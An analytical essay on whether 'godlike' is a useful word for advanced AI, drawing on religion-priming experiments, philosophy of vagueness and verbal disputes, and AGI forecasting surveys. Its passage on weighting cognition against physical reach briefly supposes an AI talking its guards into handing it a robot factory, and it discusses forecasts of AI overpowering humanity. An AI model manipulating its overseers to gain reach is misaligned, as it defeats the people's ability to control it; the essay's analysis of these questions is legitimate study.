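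In the students' answers, AI and robots formed one group, with gods nearby, and humans and animals formed another. But most of the resemblance to gods was in the negative answers. Negative attitudes to gods accounted for about 43% of the variation in negative attitudes to AI and robots, compared with only 7% for positive attitudes.

The second experiment measured associations that people might not express in a survey. Forty-nine people looked at strings of letters and pressed a key to say whether each was a real word. Twelve strings were religious words, such as "sanctuary", 12 were neutral words, such as "silhouette", and 24 were not words. Before each string, the screen showed a prime for a quarter of a second that referred to gods, artificial entities, natural entities or something irrelevant. People usually recognise a word faster after seeing a related one, so if they associate AI with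 religion, they should recognise religious words faster after a prime about AI.

| Prime | Average time for neutral words (milliseconds) | Average time for religious words (milliseconds) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gods | 662 | 603 | 59 |
| Artificial entities | 652 | 593 | 59 |
| Natural entities | 653 | 645 | 8 |
| Irrelevant | 662 | 660 | 2 |

The artificial primes helped people recognise religious words exactly as much as the divine primes did. The natural and irrelevant primes made no significant difference.

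This is evidence of an association, but it doesn't show that people think of AI as a god. The survey used a questionnaire designed for attitudes to God, which limited the similarities it could find. A student who believed in no gods and thought of AI as ordinary software might have given both low scores for anger because neither seemed like someone to be angry with. Spatola and Urbanska similarly suggest that people may group gods and machines together merely because neither is "like me". The second experiment can't rule this out, because it compared religious words only with neutral ones. Primes about AI might have had the same effect on words about ghosts or aliens.

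The samples were also small, young and mostly female, and the students in the first experiment knew little about AI. Spatola and Urbanska expect the overlap to disappear among experts. Many more people have used AI since 2020, so the result may no longer hold even for students. The paper's results section links greater interest in new technology to more negative attitudes towards AI, robots and gods, but its general discussion leaves gods out of this finding.

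Neither experiment tested the effects of the word "godlike", which is their biggest limit as evidence about whether to drop it. Nobody asked participants whether AI was all-knowing, whether disaster was inevitable or whether people could do anything about it. To test this, researchers could give two groups the same description of an AI system, call it "godlike" for only one group, and compare their answers. The existing results suggest that some people associated AI with religion before any writer had prompted them with the word. If so, avoiding "godlike" would remove only part of that association.

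### Apocalyptic language in research papers

In *AI going rogue?* (2026), Bareis, Ackerl and Heil looked for similar ideas in academic work on existential risk from AI. They searched two large journal databases in September 2024, found 188 distinct publications and narrowed them to 81 that dealt mainly with the subject. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

They often found talk of apocalypse and machines "going rogue", and in some papers an "almost messianic confidence" that AI would become conscious or surpass humans. They conclude that AGI in this literature is more of a mindset than a well-founded theory. Writers often took steady improvement in AI for granted and hardly ever discussed the chips, money, institutions and politics it depends on. Precise probabilities could make speculation look like science. Warnings of a sudden takeover suggested that humanity had only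 a brief chance to act.

The most damaging finding is that background conditions are missing. A paper that predicts disaster by 2100 without addressing who will pay for the computers treats a series of human choices as fate. Critics of religious language fear this kind of fatalism, which can appear even in a paper that never mentions God.

The findings about tone are less convincing. The search terms included "rogue AI", "human extinction" and "existential risk", so dramatic wording was bound to turn up. The researchers also left out the blogs, books and commentaries where much of this debate takes place. Dramatic wording isn't evidence that a danger is imaginary, and "extinction" is the accurate word for everyone dying. A milder word wouldn't improve a bad argument, though critics can reasonably ask whether a paper has shown that extinction is plausible.

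Bareis and colleagues also argue that because attention is limited, alarm about the distant future can draw resources away from present harms, such as AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups. This is a reason to be careful with any dramatic term, but its strength depends on how likely the distant danger is. If the danger is real, a term that fails to draw attention to it also does harm.

### The defence of a vivid word

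Technical terms can mislead by being too dull, which was Hogarth's complaint about "AGI". A politician who hears that a system will "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" may think of productivity figures. If the system could also defeat every army, "godlike" would convey the stakes better.

Religious comparisons can also raise useful questions. Stories about gods include powerful beings who are jealous, careless or cruel, so they can lead people to question whether a highly intelligent machine will be wise, as they may otherwise assume. Bylieva and Nordmann mention *The Monkey's Paw*, a story that the mathematician Norbert Wiener used to warn against trusting machines to make decisions. A father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death at work. The story vividly illustrates how a powerful machine could follow an instruction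 exactly and still do something terrible.

The critics' preferred word, "normal", also has problems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it may have made some readers think they were dismissing AI's effects. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to challenge the idea that AI is exceptional. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that even the Industrial Revolution is too small a comparison if machines replace brains, because when machines replaced muscle, people moved to mental work. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) rejects "magic" but describes AI as far more unknowable than electricity or the internet.

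The defence of the word is strongest for a headline or a speech, where a writer has a few seconds to convey that something matters. It is much weaker once people start arguing about what to do. A minister may listen because of the word "godlike", but won't know from it whether the problem is a hacking tool that thousands of people can use or a machine that nobody can stop.

### Whether "superintelligence" is any better

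The objection about scales applies with more force to "superintelligence", the obvious replacement for "God-like AI". "Superintelligence" names intelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think is the wrong thing to measure, while "godlike" is at least a claim about power. Both words cause problems when people apply them to a machine without saying what tools it has, what it can access and whether people can switch it off.

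The religious objection applies more strongly to "godlike" than to "superintelligent". Hardly anyone would worship something because it was "superintelligent", and that word doesn't imply moral authority. But people may still imagine that a superintelligent system would be omniscient. Genewein and colleagues use the technical term "ASI" and still felt the need to explain that such a system wouldn't know everything.

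A sense of inevitability and helplessness is at least as common in writing that uses the technical terms. The papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed were mostly about AGI, superintelligence and loss of control, and many still treated progress as automatic. Saying "superintelligence will arrive by 2030" can make listeners feel as powerless as saying "a god is coming". A writer who wants to avoid that effect has to say which companies would build the system, what they would need and who could stop them.

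## Whether people disagree about the word or about the world

Someone who calls today's AI agents godlike and someone who says nothing godlike is in sight may expect the same future and describe it differently, or they may expect very different futures. It is hard to tell which, because "godlike" is vague, depends on a comparison that speakers rarely state, and combines several kinds of power.

### Removing one collector at a time

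A vague term has clear cases, clear non-cases and borderline cases that no fact seems to settle. Philosophers study such terms through the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* credits the first version to Eubulides, who lived in the fourth century BC. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, gives the argument in its usual form. A million grains make a heap, and "heap" has no sharp boundary, so removing one grain can't turn a heap into something else. But if you keep removing grains one at a time, you eventually have to call a single grain a heap.

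The argument also works on the capability ladder, although it needs some preparation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a finite series of cases, ordered along a dimension that decides whether the word applies. The ladder's six steps are too far apart for that, and they don't all lie on one dimension, so the argument has to cover one stretch at a time:

1. If anything is godlike, a civilisation that captures a star's whole output is.
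2. Its swarm has billions of collectors, and losing one can't make the civilisation ordinary. The same goes for the next one, and so on until only the self-replicating factories that built them remain.
3. Closing one factory can't make the difference either. Eventually there are no factories, only an AI that could overpower humanity.
4. Making that AI very slightly worse can't matter. After enough small changes it merely matches experts, then it is an agent that works for a few hours, and finally it only answers questions.
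5. A chat assistant is therefore godlike.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, sorites arguments come in pairs, one that subtracts and one that adds. Someone could start with the chat assistant, which plainly isn't godlike, add one small improvement at a time, and conclude that a Dyson swarm isn't godlike either. People sometimes use this version unknowingly when they argue that each new AI model is only a little better than the last, so none will ever be very powerful.

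Mahtani lists three popular responses to the paradox. Epistemicists say that the word has a sharp boundary, so one particular collector makes the difference, but nobody can know which. Supervaluationists say that there are many acceptable ways to make the word precise, and that a sentence is true if it is true on all of them. Every acceptable way draws a line somewhere, so it is true that some collector makes the difference, but it isn't true of any particular collector. Degree theorists say that truth comes in degrees. Suppose 1,000 small changes separate a fully godlike technology from one that isn't godlike at all, and each makes "this is godlike" less true by 0.001. Each step of the argument then seems almost perfectly sound, but together the steps take the sentence from fully true to fully false.

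We can't use any of these theories to find a boundary. Epistemicists think there is one but that nobody can find it, and the other two groups don't think there is a single boundary. Anyone who needs a boundary has to choose one and defend the choice.

Vagueness explains little of the dispute about godlike technology. With a vague word like "heap," people hesitate over roughly the same borderline cases, and nobody insists that a heap must be as big as a mountain. People who argue about "godlike," by contrast, are often confident, and their thresholds can be four steps apart on the ladder.

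### Compared with whom

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines two people arguing about whether the basketball player Michael Jordan is tall. One means tall for an academic, and the other means tall for a basketball player. They can agree on his exact height and still contradict each other because they are using different comparison classes, the groups of people or things against which a speaker judges something.

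"Godlike" also needs a comparison class. Suppose an AI agent finds a serious flaw in a web browser overnight. The power this gives it to break into computers on the other side of the world would be incomprehensible to a medieval farmer, but the intelligence service of a large state already employs people to find such flaws. A speaker also has to decide how far a technology must surpass the comparison class, since a slight advantage isn't enough.

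Some of what looks like habituation may be a change in what people compare the technology with. A phone would seem godlike to someone from 1800 but ordinary to anyone who owns one, and both judgments can be correct.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, use the chess player Magnus Carlsen to show how easily people forget that "good" implies a comparison. Carlsen is good at chess compared with other humans, but programs on ordinary computers play far better, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he isn't "objectively good at chess". They are right that calling him good implicitly compares him with humans, but their own conclusion also relies on a comparison, with computers. Who would win a match between Carlsen and a given program is an objective fact, but whether the result makes him good depends on which opponents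 matter to the speaker.

### Two systems and two sets of weights

Even people who agree on a comparison class may care about different kinds of power, such as cognition or physical reach, meaning how much machinery a system can control. For example, one AI system might be brilliant at science but run on an isolated computer, while another might be mediocre at reasoning but control power stations and a fleet of drones.

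| | Cognition | Physical reach | Total if cognition counts for 0.8 and reach for 0.2 | Total if cognition counts for 0.3 and reach for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 9 | 1 | 7.4 | 3.4 |
| System Y | 4 | 8 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

Each total is the cognition score times its weight plus the reach score times its weight. With the first set of weights, X gets 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 1 = 7.4 and is well ahead of Y. With the second set, Y gets 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.8, twice as much as X, although neither system has changed. The ranking flips when the weight on cognition passes 7/12, or about 0.58. Two people who choose different weights will therefore still rank the systems the same way if their cognition weights are both above or both below that figure.

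Adding up weighted scores also assumes that a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, which may be wrong. If a system is only as powerful as its weakest ability allows, X scores 1, Y scores 4, and the weights no longer matter. But if X could talk its guards into giving it a robot factory, its score of 1 for reach would understate what it could do next month.

Definitions of AGI have the same problem. Goldfeder and colleagues sort them by whether the AI must already be able to do tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. This gives eight possible kinds of definition, which can differ further in how well the AI must perform.

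### Three meanings of "subjective"

People sometimes try to end an argument about godlike technology by saying that the word "godlike" is subjective. They could mean that whoever used the word hasn't said what they are comparing the technology to, that they haven't said how much each kind of power counts, or that the word expresses awe.

A speaker who has left out the comparison class or the weights can state them, and other people can then argue about the choice. The choice isn't arbitrary, because some options suit the speaker's purpose much better than others. If the purpose is to judge whether an AI could seize a country, comparing the AI with a medieval farmer makes little sense, because the country's defenders will have modern weapons. Giving physical reach almost no weight would also be a mistake, unless the AI could easily acquire more reach.

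Awe is different because no measurement could show who is right to feel it. Two people might agree that a computer-generated proof is correct and that no human could have found it, yet only one might feel in the presence of something divine. A survey could measure only how common that feeling is. If awe is the only reason for calling a machine godlike, there is nothing further to check, but awe can still be useful if it makes someone look more closely at the machine.

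Someone who says "this AI is godlike" may be expressing awe, but they may also mean that it could defeat any army on Earth. The second meaning is a factual claim, and calling it subjective dismisses it without finding out whether it is true.

### Banning the word

Chalmers offers a way to find out whether a dispute is about words. He begins with an example from the philosopher William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and the two face each other the whole time. The man has gone round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once people notice the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

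Chalmers calls a dispute verbal if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression. His test, which he calls the method of elimination, has three steps:

1. Ban the suspicious word.
2. Look for a sentence without it that the parties still disagree about, where this disagreement is part of the original one. As a rough guide, if they came to agree that the new sentence was true, they would also agree that the old one was true, and likewise if they agreed that it was false.
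3. If there is such a sentence, and the disagreement about it isn't itself verbal, the original dispute was at least partly about the world. If there isn't, it was almost certainly about the word.

The test applies to a particular pair of people, because the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair and a substantive dispute between another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all accept that steps 1 and 2 of the capability ladder already exist. The table gives the probability each assigns to each of the other steps existing by 2045.

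| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3: AI that matches experts | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Step 4: AI that exceeds or could overpower humanity | 60% | 60% | 5% |
| Step 5: self-replicating industry | 30% | 30% | 3% |
| Step 6: a Dyson swarm | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Lowest step they call "godlike" | 4 | 6 | 4 |

Ana says that godlike technology will probably arrive by 2045. Ben and Chloe both say that it won't.

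Ana and Ben give the same probability for every step, so their dispute disappears when they stop using the word "godlike". Ana and Chloe would still disagree. They use the word in the same way, but one thinks that AI at step 4 is more likely than not by 2045 and the other thinks it very unlikely. If they agreed about that, they would also agree about whether godlike technology was coming.

Ben and Chloe's apparent agreement is the most misleading. Both say "no godlike technology by 2045", but Ben thinks AI that could overpower humanity is twelve times as likely as Chloe does. Chalmers points out that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely verbal. At a public hearing, Ben and Chloe would look like two sceptics facing one alarmist, Ana, although Ben has as much reason to worry as she does.

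Ben might object that Ana is still wrong because a Dyson swarm is what "godlike" *really* means. Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with two numbered versions. Ana and Ben agree that godlike-4 technology will probably arrive and that godlike-6 technology almost certainly won't. They could study dictionaries or survey the public to find out which version best fits ordinary English, but they would learn nothing more about AI by doing so.

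The three steps are easy to misapply. If Ana and Ben ban only "godlike", they may have the same argument about "superintelligence", so they should ban close substitutes too. They may also disagree about something that isn't in the table, such as whether AI at step 4 would use its power against people, or whether anyone could switch it off. Those disagreements are serious, but they aren't about whether such AI will exist. Chalmers also allows that some words may be so basic that people can't state a real disagreement without them. "Good" might be one in a language with no other moral terms. "Godlike" isn't that basic, since the ladder describes the same technologies without it.

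Anyone who calls a dispute merely verbal also needs evidence. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that the burden of proof is heavy when the accusation is made against philosophers, because they usually choose their words carefully. The burden is probably lighter in public arguments about AI, but it helps to test the accusation on a real case.

Goldfeder and colleagues claim that human intelligence isn't general. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, rejected this in December 2025, saying that the brain is extremely general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of possible problems. Most of this dispute is about the word "general", because an idealised brain could have enormous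 range even if a real one has very little. The sides may still disagree about whether the idealised brain could learn everything computable, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider far from obvious, but the answer seems unlikely to affect anyone's forecast for AI.

### Why people keep arguing about the word

People like Ana and Ben often go on arguing even when they agree on every forecast. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain why this can be reasonable.

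In Plunkett and Sundell's simplest example, two cooks, Oscar and Callie, taste the same chili. They agree about how it tastes, but Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it isn't. In most kitchens, cooks stop adding spice once they call a dish spicy, so Callie has a good reason to resist the label if she wants more. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each speaker uses a word in their preferred way and so pressures the other to do the same. Often neither realises that they are arguing about a word.

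Plunkett and Sundell also consider a dispute with much higher stakes, in which two people argue about whether waterboarding is torture. One uses the United Nations definition, which includes severe suffering inflicted to punish someone or get information. The other uses a former US Justice Department definition, which required pain as intense as that accompanying death, organ failure or permanent damage to an important bodily function. Both may know exactly what happens to the prisoner, but the argument is still worth having because what people are willing to permit depends partly on whether they call it torture.

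The label "godlike" can affect who gets attention and money. Suppose Ana and Ben advise a minister who will fund one large programme and wants to hear only about godlike technology. Research on controlling AI is an obvious candidate if step 4 counts as godlike, but the minister can put the subject off for decades if only a Dyson swarm counts. Ben may prefer the stricter definition because he thinks the money would do more good elsewhere, or because he expects a dramatic word to cause panic.

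In that case, Plunkett and Sundell would separate the topic of Ana and Ben's argument from the motive for it. The topic is how to use "godlike", and the motive is the budget. Similarly, a couple might argue about whether Subarus are good cars because they have to buy a car together, but their argument is still about Subarus.

Goldfeder and colleagues say that much of the disagreement about AI's future comes from terminology. They spend the rest of their paper arguing that researchers should replace "AGI" with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to beat humans at any human task and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They say semantics are extremely important when people define the goal of an entire field.

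A word that adds nothing to a description of the world can still influence what people do. Goldfeder and colleagues think their term would direct researchers towards systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of the world. Yann LeCun, one of Goldfeder's three co-authors, has long promoted this approach. That doesn't make the proposal wrong, but the new label would favour one research programme over others.

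Some philosophers think Plunkett and Sundell's account claims too much. Rast, in *Metalinguistic Value Disagreement*, accepts that some disputes about values are about words, but says Plunkett and Sundell get the direction of justification backwards when they claim that speakers choose the best use of a word based on its existing social role. So if Ana wants to call AI at step 4 godlike only because the word attracts money, she still has to show that the problem deserves money. Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, argues that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Ana and Ben could disagree about the budget without arguing over a word, and they could negotiate over a word merely to keep a glossary tidy.

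Despite these objections, people sometimes have good practical reasons to argue about a label. But the objections do suggest that this is often an inefficient way to settle the practical question. Ben could accept Ana's definition and still oppose the funding. She would then have to make the case for the funding anyway, so it would usually be quicker to start there. The exception is when a rule already contains the word, because people can't apply the rule without deciding what the word covers. Any definition of "Super Intelligence" that Congress enacted would matter for this reason, even if nobody learned anything new about AI from it.

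### How technological change works

Ana and Chloe still disagree when they can't use the word "godlike", but the test doesn't explain why their forecasts differ. Fisher and Severini (2025) offer a general explanation in *Making AI Inevitable*. They claim that prominent debates about AI's future are best understood as "subjective, philosophical disagreements" about how technology changes over time, rather than objective disagreements about the technology itself.

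Fisher and Severini divide the debaters into transformationalists, who think that AI will profoundly change society, and sceptics, who doubt it. They say that anyone in this debate has to answer three questions, at least implicitly, and that science can't prove any of the answers:

1. Can people build an intelligence that isn't biological, and could they recognise it?
2. Over what period does it make sense to predict technological change?
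3. Will progress speed up, continue steadily or stagnate?

They describe the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks, which are unsolved problems in one field that hold back others. If bottlenecks grow faster than innovations, the result is stagnation. If both grow at the same rate, progress is steady. If innovations grow faster, each makes the next one easier and progress accelerates, as in Fisher and Severini's "Singularity" world.

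Much of this explanation is true. For example, the disagreement over how soon anyone could build a Dyson swarm depends mostly on how fast an economy can double. Chloe might likewise accept everything Ana says about today's models but expect shortages of chips, data or electricity to slow progress for decades. Fisher and Severini are also right that technical expertise can't settle such matters, and that philosophers of history, science and technology should have more of a say.

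Whether a machine can truly be intelligent matters much less to the debate about risk than it seems to. Some philosophers, such as John Searle, have argued that it can't. A person could agree with them and still think that machines will design weapons, run companies and defeat armies. If we stop using the word "intelligence" and ask what machines will be able to do, much of this disagreement turns out to be verbal, at least for anyone whose concern is power.

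The other two questions are partly empirical, as some of Fisher and Severini's own examples suggest. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, which hasn't happened. Theodore Modis, a leading critic of such predictions, thinks that growth usually follows an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. In 2005 he used one to predict that internet use would stabilise at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put it at about 92% in the United States today and still rising. One failed forecast doesn't refute a theory of history, and Modis had admitted that his forecast was only notional. But events can count against a view of technological change, so it isn't subjective in the way that awe is.

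Economists can also measure some of what affects whether innovations outpace bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper on research productivity, which is roughly how much progress each unit of research effort produces. They report that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, and say that transformationalists would expect it to double.

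Ana doesn't need to expect that. Progress depends on productivity multiplied by research effort, so if productivity halves every 13 years, effort has to grow by about 5.5% a year to keep progress steady. If AI systems did the research and their number doubled each year, progress would speed up even though every researcher, human or machine, was becoming less productive.

Chloe could reasonably reply that productivity may have fallen because people made the easy discoveries first. If so, a huge AI workforce would use up the remaining easy discoveries sooner, and productivity would halve in much less than 13 years. The dispute then depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows. Nobody knows the answer, but Ana and Chloe can say what evidence would change their minds, such as how much extra progress companies get when they double the number of AI systems working on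 the same problem.

This evidence is about both AI and technological change, so Fisher and Severini draw too sharp a line between the two. If AI remains a tool that people use, the history of earlier inventions is a reasonable guide to what it will do. If AI can replace most researchers, that history is a much weaker guide, because earlier inventions all depended on human researchers. What AI can do therefore affects which theory of technological change we should believe.

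Fisher and Severini also overstate what transformationalists have to prove. They say that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. But AGI could arrive after steady progress in one field, even if medicine, energy and transport stagnated. Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of AI workers, for example, doesn't depend on a law of history. Anyone who confidently predicts that AI *won't* transform society also has to defend a view of technological change, and Fisher and Severini accept that sceptics have such views.

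Their most useful warning is that beliefs about technological change can affect what happens. If companies and governments believe that AGI is inevitable, each has a strong reason to build it first, and the race may produce the AGI they expected. Ana's 60% is therefore partly a prediction about what other people will believe. If everyone shared Chloe's forecast, investors would probably spend far less on AI, which would make her forecast more likely to come true.

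## Evidence that the chosen threshold changes forecasts and advice

Nobody appears to have published a study that varies the threshold for "godlike" and measures how forecasts or advice change. The French experiments on gods and robots tested what people associate with AI, not when they expect it or what they would do about it. The best evidence is about related terms such as AGI, for which researchers have collected thousands of forecasts.

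A higher threshold should produce a later date even if forecasters reason perfectly. The more interesting questions are how much later, and whether forecasts also change when the wording changes but the threshold hardly does.

### All tasks and all occupations

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports forecasts that the group collected in October 2023 from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Different random groups of respondents often received different versions of a question.

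In one version, 1,714 people answered questions about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In the other, 774 people answered questions about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. Both versions included instructions to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about feasibility, not adoption.

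Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The table gives that year for each survey. The figures for the latest survey come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

| When researchers answered | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
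|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job too. Full automation should therefore become feasible at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence, or earlier. Researchers instead put it decades later, and a difference in difficulty can't explain that gap.

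Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap, but they point to two other differences between the questions. Only the task question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who feared a world war might give a later date for occupations. The occupation question also came at the end of a series in which respondents had made forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. After thinking about such a job, people may find it harder to believe that machines will soon do all jobs. The effect of these earlier questions seems the likelier explanation for most of the gap, but the survey can't separate the two.

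Even when the definition is fixed, the forecast date depends on how the question is asked. According to AI Impacts, half of those who got the task question estimated how many years it would take for the probability of high-level machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date was 17 years away for people who named years and 34 years away for people who gave probabilities. Two surveys could therefore differ by 17 years even if their respondents agree.

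For a third method, researchers estimated how far their own area of AI had moved towards human level since they started working in it. At that rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, which is much closer to the forecast of 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 for all occupations. The task forecast could still be wrong, because progress in one area could stall and the hardest areas could take much longer than the median one.

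AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations. This makes sense if both are noisy estimates of the same event. But the combined forecast alone doesn't show how strongly the answers depend on the question's wording.

The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses and got a response rate of 10%. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues that supplied the addresses. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, and they predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos Preview. This makes them poor evidence of what researchers think today, but they are better evidence about the effect of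 wording, since both questions went to researchers from the same pool at the same time and the gap was still 56 years.

The choice of question can reverse the apparent trend. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast for all tasks moved one year earlier, while the forecast for all occupations moved 28 years later. Someone who followed only the occupations forecast would have concluded that researchers were becoming much more doubtful about AI. Since 2022 both forecasts have moved much earlier, so the recent trend doesn't depend on the choice of question.

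Wording also affects estimates of danger, though less strongly. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question described it.

### From human level to far above it

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to suppose that high-level machine intelligence already existed, and to estimate the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years and within thirty years. The median answers were 10% and 60%. This question is close to asking how long it takes to get from step 3 of the capability ladder to step 4, although being better at every profession isn't quite the same as being able to overpower humanity.

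On those figures, the median researcher's date for even odds of reaching the higher bar would be somewhat less than thirty years after the date for the lower one. Defining "godlike" as vastly superhuman AI rather than expert-level AI could therefore delay a forecast by a couple of decades or more. Rewording "tasks" as "occupations" had more than twice this large effect.

In a much smaller online survey in October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about two thresholds, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said that AGI already existed. Only 5.9% said the same of superintelligence, which would considerably surpass the best human experts. The sample is too small to represent the field, but the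 result suggests that if "godlike" meant superintelligence, most researchers who think AGI exists would deny that godlike technology does.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, asks separately about a "weakly general" AI and the "first general AI system", a harder target that includes a robotics requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveyed its own panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires the AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

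| Forecasters | Target | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AGI by the demanding definition | 2047 |
| Institute's experts | AGI by the demanding definition | 2050 |

The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Someone who accepts that figure, and gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050 overall (0.8 × 0.5). Their even-odds date would be later than 2050, so the gap between the institute's experts and Metaculus is probably wider than the table shows.

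Some of the gap is surely due to the institute's higher bar, because Metaculus forecasters themselves add four years when they go from the weaker target to the stronger one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, explains why forecasting sites tend to use lower bars. Their questions need exact criteria for how they will be settled, which usually leaves a narrower target than people have in mind when they talk about AGI.

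But the forecasters are different people, and Metaculus may attract those who already expect rapid progress. They were also answering different sorts of question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel whether most panellists would *agree* that AGI existed, so an expert who expected AGI in 2040 but thought colleagues would be slow to acknowledge it could reasonably give a later date. According to a comment below the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier report presented a forecast of what panellists would say about rapid AI progress as if it were the probability of rapid progress itself, and the institute corrected it after a critic complained. Researchers would have to ask both groups about both definitions, using the same form of question, to find out how much of the gap comes from the definition.

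People also disagree about targets that need almost no interpretation. The Millennium Prize Problems are famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at about 81% or more, while another quarter put it at about 30% or less. Different definitions of "AGI" can't explain that gap. Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions explain some of the disagreement about AGI, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different views.

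Their review, which language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked and revised, also mixes up definitions. It says that "full automation of labor" requires economic deployment as well as capability, though the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption. Another chapter describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. A reader who relied on the review would wrongly think that these differences in definition explained the 69-year gap.

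### Eight weeks of argument

Giving two opposed groups the same definitions is a better way to separate disagreements about words from disagreements about beliefs. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues did this for the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

The participants were 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, recruited through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project and is now called Coefficient Giving. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, and the other two were experts. For eight weeks, both groups read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the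 median worried participant for 31.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median worried participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, initial forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| "Powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

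"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The two camps almost exactly agreed on how likely it was to come, with the sceptics very slightly more confident. A poll that used this definition of "godlike" would therefore find almost no disagreement, but the same people's forecast dates would be 405 years apart if "godlike" meant AI that has displaced humans as the main force in the world.

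The two groups answered the same questions, so their disagreement about what happens after AI becomes very capable would remain even if nobody used the word "godlike". Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need people. Those points help explain why AI would not take over as the main force immediately, but the sceptics' dates imply a delay of about 350 years after the end of this century, by which they strongly expected powerful AI. Rosenberg and colleagues say that this gap needs more research.

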